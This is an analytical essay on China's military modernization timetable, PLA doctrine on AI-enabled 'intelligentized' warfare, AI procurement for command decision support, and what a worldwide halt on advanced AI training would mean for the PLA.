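# China's plans for AI in warfare and what a worldwide ban on advanced AI would cost its military

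## The PLA's modernization timetable and the 2027 goal

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is China's military and includes all of the country's armed services, among them the navy, the air force and the missile force. It belongs to the Chinese Communist Party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping, the party's leader, has chaired since 2012. PLA thinkers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to decide future wars, and the PLA is trying to build AI into its headquarters, weapons and supply system, with target dates in 2027, 2035 and the middle of the century.

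The PLA is a party's army, so it may have to fight foreign enemies or keep the party in power at home, and specialists disagree about which job shapes it more. *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Tirk 2026) argues firmly that foreign war does. Part of its evidence is that the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that has answered only to the party's military leadership since 2018, now deals with unrest. The PLA, meanwhile, sends carrier groups far into the Pacific and rehearses operations around Taiwan, neither of which helps against a crowd in a Chinese city. Tirk argues that the capabilities the modernization goals require wouldn't help there either.

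### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA planners divide modernization into three stages. Mechanization means putting troops and guns in motorized and armored vehicles. For example, marines who once needed boats to reach a beach now ride ashore in amphibious fighting vehicles.

Informatization is the PLA's term for linking weapons, sensors and headquarters through networks and data. Tirk describes a small example from summer 2024, when the PLA sent a battalion-sized force far from home for an exercise with Tanzania. Part of a communications regiment from the new Information Support Force went with it and helped set up the networks linking the force's command posts to a theater headquarters in China.

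Intelligentization means building AI into this machinery. Suppose a satellite sends radar images of a thousand miles of ocean. An informatized force can get those images to the right headquarters quickly, but people still have to search them. In an intelligentized force, software would pick out the warships and suggest to a staff officer which missile unit could reach each one.

China's current five-year plan calls for the "integrated" development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. Official language has moved away from treating them as stages to be completed in order, as their names suggest. Developing them together is practical because military AI depends on the other two. Recognition software is useless to a unit whose data links cannot deliver the images, and a perfect recommendation to fire does little good if the launcher cannot get into position.

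### The three dates

Xi set the two later dates in his report to the party's 19th congress in October 2017. China is to "basically" complete the modernization of its national defense and armed forces by 2035, and the PLA is to be a "world-class" force by mid-century. Earlier plans had set basic modernization for mid-century, so Xi brought it forward by about fifteen years. The report also set a nearer target of basically completing mechanization by 2020.

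As that year ended, the party needed a new near-term date. In October 2020, the communiqué of a Central Committee meeting introduced a "centenary goal" for 2027, the hundredth anniversary of the PLA's founding on August 1, 1927. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report* also dates Xi's public announcement of the goal to that month. Officials now call the 2027, 2035 and mid-century goals the new "three-step" strategy.

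What the 2027 goal asks for is harder to pin down, because the party has published the name of the goal and very little of its content. Outside analysts fill the gap from PLA writings. In its annual report to Congress, the US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon lists three capabilities that the PLA must have by then:

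- "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan
- "strategic counterbalance" against the United States, in nuclear weapons and other strategic fields
- "strategic deterrence and control" over other countries in the region

Tirk gives a similar account, in which the PLA should have made enough progress in all three stages, and in reorganization and procurement, to force unification on Taiwan even if the United States intervenes.

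Tirk mentions AI explicitly in describing the 2035 goal, which is for the PLA to be an intelligentized force that can use AI to shape the flow of information in a war and so gain freedom to move. Tirk describes the mid-century goal as becoming the world's strongest military, which goes somewhat further than the official phrase, since a world-class army need not be the best one. If Tirk is right, the PLA has until 2035 to complete most of its intelligentization and needs only to have started by 2027. A halt to AI development in the next few years would therefore come in the middle of the program.

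### A target, an order and a plan

Much American writing conflates the centenary goal with a claim about Taiwan. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned the Senate that China might move against the island within six years. According to Fox News, the period up to 2027 became known in Washington as the "Davidson Window". In 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said that, according to US intelligence, Xi had told the PLA to be ready to invade by 2027. Burns added that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

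Retellings often omit the second half of the statement. Noury (2025), in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reports as fact that Xi has told his forces to be ready to seize Taiwan by 2027. In its own summary, the Pentagon writes that Beijing expects to have a military that could win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. Both sentences describe readiness, but a hurried reader can easily mistake 2027 for a date of attack.

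In their yearly threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies wrote that China's leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification, as quoted in Defense News' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). The agencies also judged that Chinese officials see an amphibious invasion as extremely challenging and fairly likely to fail. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) presents this as a contradiction of the widespread interpretation of Burns's words. It does contradict that interpretation but not what Burns actually said, since a government can order its army to be ready for a war that it has no plan to start. Bryce Barros, a defense analyst at the Taiwanese institute INDSR, complained about this confusion of capabilities with intent in TaiwanPlus's *China Has No Plans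 To Invade Taiwan in 2027*.

The 2027 goal is a modernization target that the party has publicly announced. The order to be ready for Taiwan is an American intelligence finding, which is plausible because it closely fits the capabilities that analysts infer from the target. There is no good public evidence of a decision to invade in 2027.

### How far the PLA has come

Measured by equipment, the PLA's progress is very impressive. The Pentagon reports that China's announced defense budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year as party leader, and believes that PLA strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China. Noury cites two more Pentagon estimates. The navy should have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, six more than now and only two fewer than the United States has, and the stock of nuclear warheads, in the low 600s at the end of 2024, should pass 1,000 by 2030. CBS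 News reported a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States (*China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, December 4, 2026).

Assessments of whether the PLA can use all this in a war are more reserved. The Pentagon wrote in December 2025 of "steady progress" toward the 2027 goals. Three months later, the intelligence agencies called the PLA's progress on the forces it would use to take Taiwan "steady but uneven". Even Tirk, who has little patience with people who dismiss the PLA, concluded in April 2026 that it had not reached the 2027 benchmark.

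The most detailed recent criticism comes from Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) in *Peace Disease*, a November study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They grant that China has improved "almost across the board". But every PLA unit has a political commissar beside its military commander, and they expect this double command to slow decisions and discourage initiative in combat, especially after Xi's purge of senior officers. They also doubt that the services can fight well together, and they consider anti-submarine warfare a critical weakness. They say corruption may have left the force with defective weapons and falsified training records. They expect serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means finding, hitting and assessing targets that were not on a list before the battle.

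Jones and colleagues set out to look for weaknesses, as a counterweight to studies that dwell on strengths, and relied in part on interviews with officers of countries that face the PLA, so they were likely to find some. Still, their list fits what other observers report. Software might ease two of the weaknesses on it, slow command and poor dynamic targeting, by sorting reports faster than a staff can or by spotting a launcher before it moves. The PLA therefore wants AI partly to fix what it does badly, and an AI program aimed at those weaknesses could help it more than it would help a force without them. That depends on whether the software works in units with the habits that Jones and colleagues describe, which nobody outside China can easily check. Experts told Euronews, in *'AI is the key to global power status'* (2026), that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, despite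 the public displays of autonomous drones and robot dogs.

### The five-year plan and Xi's July speech

The best public statement of what the PLA intends to do next is in China's fifteenth five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The National People's Congress, the country's legislature, adopted it in March 2026. In *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare*, an article for the defense publisher Janes, Nishanth P interprets the plan as prioritizing AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and the networks that connect them.

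The military part takes up two of sixty-two chapters. In Euclera's English translation, China will "fast-track the development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities", meaning, in the last case, ways to defeat an enemy's drones and AI. It will also develop new kinds of forces at scale, extend its military information network and make more use of its data, "so as to develop an intelligent military system". This wording treats informatization, the work on networks and data, as a means to intelligentization.

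In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang compares the new plan with those of 2016 and 2021. Unmanned and intelligent warfare, military data resources and an intelligentized military system all appear for the first time in a five-year plan under Xi. ("Intelligent" and "intelligentized" are two translations of one Chinese word.) Much of the rest repeats older plans, which Tang takes as a sign that earlier reforms fell short. For example, the planners want a "green channel" to bring advanced civilian technology into the military faster. The party has pursued that aim for years, and the PLA's newspaper warned in 2019 that the effort was slow or even stalling in some regions. The channel matters a great deal for AI because civilian companies build China's leading general-purpose models.

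The plan shows what the leadership wants but gives almost no indication of how much. It sets a target for the volume of timber in China's forests, 22.4 billion cubic meters, but none for drones, computing power or AI systems in service.

On July 30, 2026, Xi took up the same theme at a regular study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for work on the information network "to gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also told the leadership to meet the 2027 goal and to make "decisive progress" toward the modernization due in 2035. Xinhua's longer Chinese report (2026) ties both demands to the 2026–2030 period. The phrase about an intelligent military system already appears in the Chinese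 text of the plan, printed in the gazette of the legislature's Standing Committee (2026), and Xi added only the word "gradually". He was putting his personal authority behind a line of the plan, not launching a crash program, and if anything he allowed more time to carry it out.

In *The Key Leg of "Decisive Progress"*, an article in the PLA's newspaper that October, Cao, Zhou and Sun (2026) describe the five years to 2030 as the link between the 2027 goal and the 2035 one. They write that in those years the PLA must seize the chance that new technology offers to overtake on the bend, or to overtake by changing lanes. These are stock Chinese images for a latecomer who passes the leader where the road turns, or on a road that the leader has not taken. The article is exhortation and proves nothing about results, but it shows the PLA's hope that a military that is behind can get ahead during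 a period of rapid technical change.

### Some terms from AI

Whether a ban on advanced AI would block the PLA's modernization depends on which kinds of AI the PLA needs.

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer creates a model by running through many examples and adjusting the parameters a little each time until the model's outputs are good. Inference means running an existing model, such as when a chatbot answers a question or a drone's software examines a camera image. Once training is over, the owner can copy the model and run it for years without further training.

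Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. Inference takes far less computation, about $2N$ operations per token, or about $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ for a 500-word answer.

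A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can write code, translate an intercepted message and draft a plan. Narrow AI is trained for one task, such as recognizing ships in radar images, and training it can take far less computation. Suppose an image recognizer needs 10 billion operations to process a picture, or 30 billion when it is also learning from it. Training it on a million pictures, with 100 passes through the full set, takes $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. That is one two-millionth of the language model's total, and a single H100 could do it in about two hours.

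Many general-purpose models fall between these extremes. They are somewhat behind the frontier, and some are available for anyone to download and run. A military can adapt one to its own documents or sensors with a little further training. So it matters whether each of the PLA's planned uses of AI needs only a small narrow system, an existing general model, or a model more capable than any that exists today.

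A worldwide, verified halt to training more capable general AI would directly affect only the last of these needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, published a draft agreement for such a halt in November 2025. The halt would also constrain the United States, the "strong enemy" against which the Pentagon says the PLA measures itself, so its effect on China's relative position depends on what each military would lose. If the PLA lost a useful tool and the American military lost a better one, China would be worse off than it had hoped but stronger relative to the United States. If AI is where the PLA could have overtaken the American military, the halt would instead preserve an American lead.

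## The doctrine of intelligentized warfare

Chinese officers had been writing about computers and networks in war for many years before March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Go has far too many possible positions for any computer to work through, and players had long treated skill at it as a matter of judgment. AlphaGo's win therefore suggested that a machine might one day plan better than a general. Within weeks, *China Military Science*, the country's leading military journal, printed a summary of a workshop on what the match meant for military command.

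PLA writers settled on the term intelligentized warfare for war between intelligentized forces, in which much depends on which side understands the battle sooner and acts on that understanding. From the start, it was unclear how much this would differ from earlier war. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida (2022) describes a debate in which PLA writers thought the change could be revolutionary, depending on how far AI developed. A halt to AI development would therefore affect whether the doctrine's largest claims come true.

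### From 2016 to the 2020 textbook

The leadership took up the idea quickly. In his report to the October 2017 party congress, Xi called for faster development of military intelligentization. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the CMC's science and technology commission, saw AI as a rare opportunity for China to overtake its rivals, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

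In July 2019 the government included the idea in a defense white paper, its public statement of military policy. The official English version, quoted by War on the Rocks, states that war is evolving toward its informatized form, while "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese phrase is closer to "the first signs have appeared", but both versions describe a form of war that had barely begun.

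A year later China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's senior commanders, revised its textbook, the *Science of Military Strategy*. Joel Wuthnow, an American specialist, compared the new edition with the 2017 one in *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*, published in China Brief. The textbook's postscript says that one reason for the revision was the shift in warfare from informatization to intelligentization. A new passage on "informationized local wars" (regional wars that networked forces fight for limited aims) says their "intelligentized features" are becoming steadily clearer. Most chapters on the individual services now list intelligentization among the service's development goals. The navy chapter, for instance, calls for research on "intelligentized equipment", where the older edition discussed only mechanized and informatized systems.

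Analysts disagree about how significant this is. Mayer (2025) writes in *Codifying intelligentized warfare* that the textbook makes intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict. The passages that Wuthnow quotes don't support this. They still describe informatized wars, with AI as a growing feature, and Wuthnow concludes that the edition is not a fundamental rethinking of Chinese strategy. The textbook made AI part of what every senior officer has to learn, but not the foundation of Chinese strategy.

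Official texts have since become firmer about the direction but not much more precise. In September 2021 the PLA still had no definition of intelligentization and no formal plan for it, according to Bassler and Noon (2021) in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. In his report to the 2022 party congress, Xi told the PLA to study the characteristics of informatized and intelligentized war, which suggests that it did not yet know them. In March 2026 the military's spokesman at the legislature named intelligentization for the first time among the priorities for new defense spending. Guo (2026), writing in the party-owned newspaper Global Times, asked a Chinese military expert what this meant. The expert said the PLA had basically completed mechanization and made important progress on informatization, but had only just started work on intelligentization.

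### How a war is supposed to be won

The theory's central idea is older than the PLA's interest in AI. After watching American-led forces defeat Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, PLA theorists concluded that modern wars are contests between "systems of systems", meaning whole forces regarded as networks. PLA texts commonly divide such a system into parts for command, reconnaissance, firepower, support and "information confrontation", which covers jamming, hacking and the defense against both. In this view, an aircraft carrier is dangerous because it receives targeting information from satellites, patrol aircraft and headquarters ashore, and because tankers and supply ships keep it going. Without them, it can find and strike targets only over a much smaller area.

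This leads to a method of attack called system destruction warfare. The attacker finds the nodes that the rest of the enemy force depends on, such as command posts, relay satellites and fuel depots, and disables them with missiles, jamming or cyberattacks. The aim is to paralyze the enemy by leaving its units unable to act together, rather than to sink every ship or kill every soldier.

Some simple arithmetic shows the attraction. Suppose that a fleet can hit a target only if it detects it, tracks it, relays the data, decides to fire and guides the missile home. If the steps succeed independently, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_5$, the chance of a hit is

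$$P = p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4 \, p_5$$

If every step works 90% of the time, $P$ is about 59%. If the attacker jams the relay so that it works only 30% of the time, $P$ falls to about 20%. The fleet has not lost a ship or missile, but the effect is about the same as destroying two thirds of its firepower.

A defender can respond by adding spare links. In the same calculation, if the fleet has four independent relays and the attacker degrades each of them to 30%, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, and $P$ recovers to about 50%. A force with many spare links has few key nodes. System destruction therefore works best against a concentrated enemy that has not prepared for it, and an opponent who reads PLA textbooks has a strong reason to spread out.

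In the theory, AI helps with the difficult task of choosing the right nodes. The Pentagon reports that in 2021 the PLA began to discuss a new "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would use a network of sensors and headquarters, with big-data analysis and AI, to quickly find the vulnerable points in the American operational system. It would then combine forces from several domains (land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum) in precise strikes on those points. Much of what English-language readers know about the concept comes from the Pentagon's summary, and the concept matches American worries so neatly that the summary deserves a little caution. But the concept is consistent with the 2020 textbook, in which Wuthnow found a new statement that the basic form of operations had moved from "integrated joint operations" to "multi-domain integrated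 joint operations".

The last step concerns time. Officers in many countries describe combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA). Suppose a mobile missile launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes. A staff that takes 30 minutes to get from the first image to an order to fire will hit an empty field, however accurate its missiles are. If software cuts the cycle to 10 minutes, the staff can hit the launcher. If the launcher's crew also gets better software and moves after five minutes, the advantage disappears. In this theory, speed matters mainly in relation to the enemy's. The analysis in War on the Rocks similarly describes the PLA's ultimate goal as the ability to adapt its own system of systems faster than its adversary can.

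This theory predicts victory for whichever side has the better network, the better analysis and the shorter cycle, so it does not favor China in particular. The PLA developed it largely by studying how the United States fights. The theory also implies that a PLA that relies on AI and data links will have more key nodes to lose.

### The cognitive domain

Wuthnow reports that the 2020 textbook adds a cognitive domain to the usual ones. This domain consists of what people perceive, believe and decide, such as a radar operator's judgment that a blip is a decoy or a cabinet's belief that a war is lost. The physical domain includes ships and missiles, and the information domain includes the data that passes between them.

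According to a Bloomberg story carried by the Ukrainian site Internetua, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in August 2026 that cognitive warfare, rather than the traditional physical sphere, will be the core of advanced combat power. Zhu wants the PLA to use AI to stay ahead of an opponent in situational awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. The spelling of Zhu's name here is transliterated from Ukrainian.

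One argument for such a ranking follows from system destruction. Weapons and networks serve people's decisions, so an enemy who misjudges the situation or gives up need not be destroyed. That makes people the most valuable nodes. Some Chinese theorists therefore make direct control of the enemy's will the main idea of intelligentized warfare, with "control of the brain" as an objective alongside control of the air.

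The PLA is a party army whose first duty is to keep its soldiers loyal to the party, so it also naturally sees the mind as a place that an enemy can attack. The 2020 textbook has a new section on wartime political work, whose tasks include unifying the thinking of China's own side, controlling military news and "breaking enemy resolve". The section calls for a "new model" that joins political work to network operations and makes more use of social media. It also warns that enemy psychological warfare and attempts to incite defections are becoming "increasingly intense" as war becomes informatized and intelligentized.

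A more recent reason is AI. Earlier machines extended an army's strength and senses, but AI takes over some of its judgment, so engineers can now work on improving the quality of that judgment.

These arguments use the word "cognition" for two different projects. One is to improve the PLA's own understanding and decisions, which exercises can test to some degree. The other is to change what Taiwanese voters or American officers believe and want, which nobody can reliably measure before a war. Success in the first would be little evidence of success in the second. In the same article, Zhu also calls for concentrated effort on hypersonic weapons, anti-ship ballistic missiles and unmanned systems, arguing that fairly small investments there can bring China large strategic gains.

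### What PLA authors argue in 2026

In a *PLA Daily* article of November 12, Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) give the most systematic recent statement of the doctrine. They expect combat systems to become intelligentized in three stages.

In the enabling stage, a force adds AI to its existing staffs and units, which do particular jobs better, collect data and learn how far to trust the software. In the restructuring stage, AI has become indispensable and the organization changes around it, with flatter command, mixed units and some autonomy for machines. In the stage of autonomous evolution, the combat system perceives, decides, coordinates and improves itself, while people set its rules and supervise. Humans move from approving each step ("in the loop") to watching and intervening ("on the loop") and possibly, in the end, to being "outside the loop", although Sheng and colleagues insist that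 people remain the final arbiters.

The enabling stage mostly needs existing kinds of software, such as image recognizers and route planners. Sheng and colleagues leave open whether autonomous evolution, the last stage, would require general AI more advanced than today's or only many narrow systems that keep retraining on new data. A ban would therefore leave the enabling stage largely unaffected but might block autonomous evolution.

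They also change the theory of victory. In older wars, they argue, each side's strength was more or less fixed when the fighting began. In an intelligentized war, a force keeps learning by feeding battlefield data back into its algorithms, so the side that improves faster gains more the longer the war lasts. This is hard to reconcile with the older hope of quickly paralyzing the enemy, and it makes the ability to retrain models during a war more important. Retraining narrow AI, such as a model that recognizes ships or drones, takes little computation.

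Twelve days later, in the same newspaper, Zhang Guangshan and Meng (2026) wrote about how commanders will think. They argue that commanders used to have too little information and now get far too much, so software's main task is to discard information. They propose that people judge what kind of situation they face and machines do the measuring. They also advise commanders to stop looking for the single best plan, because it keeps changing in a fast battle with many variables. Instead, they would have the system list the options with their odds and downsides, and the commander choose one that is good enough and easy to adapt.

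Zhu had argued three months earlier that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. The two positions require different software and leave the commander with different amounts to decide. Senior PLA authors disagree in print over this basic question, which suggests that the PLA has no settled doctrine on it yet. *PLA Daily* does have a standing position that AI cannot replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that it will hold.

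Another disagreement is about how much technology can do by itself. An October article, *Grasping the Timing and Momentum of Military Intelligentization* (2026), opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that technical advances, once armies adopt them, change the way of fighting almost by force and often against the commanders' will. *Military Rules Before Algorithms* (2026), published earlier that month, argues nearly the opposite, that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone and that a technical lead does not automatically become fighting power. It also repeats the white paper's seven-year-old phrase that the first signs of intelligentized war have appeared.

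Zhang Xicheng (2026), in a *PLA Daily* commentary of November 25, complains that some units have new intelligentized platforms but still plan and use them with the mindset of mechanized war. Zhang warns that without shared data and trained people, even advanced AI equipment is only a scattering of "technological ornaments". This criticism is stronger evidence than the praise around it, since an official newspaper has little motive to invent shortcomings in its own army. It is also consistent with outside analysts' complaints about rigid command. Zhang is less hopeful than the writers who promised in October that China could overtake on the bend, and thinks that a force that falls even slightly behind will rarely get another chance to overtake.

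The PLA has no recent war of its own to learn from, and its discussion of intelligentized warfare draws on foreign ones. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (April 2026) noted that PLA commentary on American wartime use of AI was increasing. American forces used AI to help plan their air campaign against Iran, so PLA authors can now study how a rival uses AI in war as well as their own predictions.

### Doctrine, teaching and opinion

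Chinese military texts differ greatly in authority, and the most binding ones are secret, but American writers often call anything a Chinese officer has published "PLA doctrine."

| Text | Who issues it | What outsiders can read | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military strategic guidelines; outline for joint operations (2020) | Central Military Commission | Little beyond their existence and general direction | How the PLA has orders to fight |
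| Party congress reports, five-year plans, white papers | Party and government | The full text, usually with a few phrases on AI | What the leadership has committed itself to |
| *Science of Military Strategy* | National Defense University | The full text | What senior officers learn |
| *PLA Daily* theory articles, *China Military Science* | Individual officers and scholars | The articles | What authors propose and editors accept |

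Wuthnow calls books like this textbook "doctrinal teaching materials" and says they are not doctrine in themselves. He adds that the drafters probably had access to classified documents, including the strategic guidelines, so changes between editions can hint at what those documents contain. His description is more careful than that of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, the US Air Force body that published a translation in its *In Their Own Words* series and presents the book as a "capstone document" on China's current military strategy. The institute also used an automated engine to produce its translation, which matters because interpretations in this field can depend heavily on whether a phrase means "on the horizon" or "has begun to appear".

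By this measure, the direction toward intelligentized warfare is authoritative, and so is the recognition of the cognitive domain as a domain of war. Ranking cognition above everything else is the opinion of Zhu and like-minded theorists. The three stages and the idea of humans outside the loop are only proposals by Sheng and colleagues, despite their confident tone.

Rong and Hu (2025), of the National Defense University's joint operations college, wrote in *PLA Daily* about war with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across nearly all mental work. Hu Xiaofeng was a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so colleagues will have read the article with respect, but it is still two scholars' speculation rather than policy. Bassler and Noon found other writers who expected *Star Wars* to "become a reality", but warned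 that such writings are not authoritative, though they share common themes.

### How outsiders know, and how well

Most of what foreigners know about the PLA's ideas on AI comes from reading large numbers of such articles. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. It drew on 16 academic journals, such as *Tactical Missile Technology* and the *Journal of National University of Defense Technology*, as well as *PLA Daily*, state television and statements by senior officers. Some of the journals belong to PLA institutions, and others are general AI or defense-industry journals in which PLA researchers often publish.

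Wang and colleagues built their list of journals by "snowballing", starting with some and adding others as they came across them, and kept those with several AI articles by PLA-affiliated authors. The sample can therefore show what PLA researchers write about AI, but not how important AI is in PLA thinking as a whole. The team defends the sample as representative partly because its themes match the PLA's public goals, which is somewhat circular. For many articles, the team had only an abstract or a summary. Because the articles were so recent, it could not use citations to identify the influential ones.

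They are right to worry most about the gap between theory and practice. Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion of two central promises, faster OODA cycles and machines that work together, but no evidence of concrete use. Secrecy could explain some of that, but the theory of victory depends on these abilities, and the public record up to mid-2025 does not show that the PLA had them.

PLA authors do write about the dangers of military AI, though how much a reader finds also depends on the choice of texts. In the RAND review, Wang and colleagues saw little attention to escalation or to AI that escapes human control, and offered several possible reasons, including that such debate takes place in classified journals. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, read about 370 theory articles that *PLA Daily* printed in 2023 and found both concerns.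 The newspaper's essayists probably discuss matters that engineers leave out of papers on target recognition. In November 2026 Sheng and colleagues devoted a section of their article to risks. They warn of opaque models, of one poisoned or broken node bringing down an entire system, and of autonomous weapons that make wars easier to start, and they call for international red lines.

Procurement notices show what PLA units want badly enough to pay for. CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs), public notices in which PLA units ask companies to bid, from 2023 and 2024. An RFP can describe a product, its required performance and sometimes a budget, which makes it far more concrete than an essay on the future of war. But the unit may still cancel the purchase, or the product may fail. CSET also has a separate collection of 2,857 AI-related contract award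 notices from the same two years. An award is a step closer to delivery because the PLA has chosen a supplier. Because the two collections are separate, dividing one number by the other doesn't give the share of requests that the PLA fulfilled.

The RFPs are also all unclassified and include no major weapons, which limits their use in estimating what China would lose under a ban. They are good evidence about office software, data tools, small drones and research projects, but provide no basis for judging the AI inside the PLA's missiles, warships and combat aircraft.

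## AI as an aid to commanders

In the RFPs that CSET collected, PLA units asked for AI decision support systems, among other products. This software combines information and proposes options to a commander, who then decides. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the RFPs that concern command, intelligence and targeting.

### From raw reports to a list of options

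At the strategic level, the software works mostly on public information. PLA units want it to collect news, social media posts and business data from the web, map events and show how they are developing. In one request, the PLA asks for software that sorts events of a certain type by time, place and circumstances and predicts where they will lead. The PLA wants forecasts of social unrest, political tension and natural disasters, among other things. Another request is for several large models linked so that they can work together on video, images, speech, text and code. The commander receives a picture of the situation and a forecast, and in at least one RFP the PLA also asks for help in planning a response.

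At the tactical level, AI has to turn data from radars, drones and satellites into an answer within minutes. One unit asked for a "collaborative tactical cloud", in effect a shared pool of data that lets forces in different domains scout and fire for one another with little delay. Another wanted software that matches intelligence from several sources by target location, so that a radar contact and a drone image of the same launcher appear as one entry. A third request was for a system that can control more than 80 airborne assets at once, over distances of more than 200 miles.

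Once the software has a list of targets and a list of weapons, it has to match them. Suppose each missile hits with probability $p$, and $n_j$ missiles go to target $j$, which is worth $v_j$ points. The expected damage is

$$D = \sum_j v_j \left[1 - (1-p)^{n_j}\right]$$

If a commander has three missiles that each hit half the time, and two target ships worth 10 and 4 points, firing all three at the 10-point ship scores 8.75 points on average. Firing two at the 10-point ship and one at the 4-point ship scores 9.5, so the software would rank that plan first. A laptop can do this calculation, and militaries have used optimization programs on larger versions for decades. Getting the inputs right is harder, because someone has to decide what each ship is worth and the estimate of the hit probability $p$ has to be fairly accurate.

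Two officers from an air defense brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, propose going beyond decision support in a 2025 article translated by Wang and colleagues. They describe the system in terms borrowed from delivery and ride-hailing apps. Headquarters would post a list of targets in real time, and the system would compare the available weapons, assign the strikes and link up the units by itself, so the commander would no longer choose among options.

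Most of the RFPs have small budgets, and their deadlines are often only three to six months, which suggests the PLA was buying prototypes. Probasco and colleagues have no evidence on how well the products worked or whether any unit adopted them. Some prototypes exist. Defense One (2025) describes one called "Aiwu LLM+", an assistant from a lab at the People's Armed Police Engineering University that uses language models to help plan tasks within a command system.

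### Why the PLA wants it more than most

Every large military wants such software. The United States has the Maven Smart System and Ukraine has Delta. The PLA has an additional reason, which is that it doubts its own officers. Its name for the problem is the "five incapables". According to this slogan, some officers cannot:

- judge a situation for themselves
- understand what their superiors intend
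- make operational decisions
- deploy their forces
- deal with the unexpected

Foreigners easily overlook such criticism. Blasko testified to a commission that advises the US Congress that the PLA spells these slogans out when they are new and later uses only the short form, which readers may take for boilerplate. The five incapables are partly meant to make officers study harder, so the leadership has some reason to exaggerate the problem but little reason to invent it. Air University's *The Human Dimension of the PLA* summarizes a 2024 thesis by Brandon Amico, a US Air Force major, who reads the slogan as a sign that the PLA doesn't trust its commanders to act on their own.

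Some of the weakness comes from a long peace. The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and performed rather poorly. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports several consequences that Jones and colleagues describe. The air force last shot down a manned aircraft in 1967. Exercises are often scripted or too easy, and Chinese studies have called the pilots' training "nanny-style". One mistake can end a career, so officers avoid risks. The United States hasn't fought a major power recently either, as Jones and colleagues concede, but its officers have planned and run real campaigns, most recently against Iran.

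The dual command of commander and commissar adds to the difficulty. T2COM's *PLAA Political Officers* (2025), a US Army study, says this arrangement gives units a common purpose and a quick response to soldiers' problems but weakens unity of command. Jones and colleagues advise the United States and its partners to attack the PLA's networks in a war, partly to turn commissars and commanders against each other. They expect the standing joint headquarters that the PLA has set up over the past decade to help the services fight together, but think the necessary habits will take much longer to form. SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), a German study, says these habits must wait for a new generation of commanders.

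SWP also points to a contradiction between PLA doctrine and Xi's leadership. The doctrine prescribes mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and leaves the method to subordinates, but Xi has centralized decisions and insists on strict party discipline. Decision-support software could push the PLA in either direction. It could let a battalion commander judge a situation without waiting for instructions, or let a general at theater headquarters direct each battalion in detail. A leadership that distrusts its officers will be tempted to use it for detailed control, which works only as long as the data links do. However, the PLA may loosen its command system, according to a report described in Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). That would relieve much of the weakness without any AI.

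### The purge at the top

The current purge began in July 2023, when Xi removed the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. China Leadership Monitor counts several dozen generals and admirals dismissed after that. Nine officers were purged in October 2025, including a vice chairman of the CMC. In January 2026 the Ministry of National Defense announced investigations of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations.

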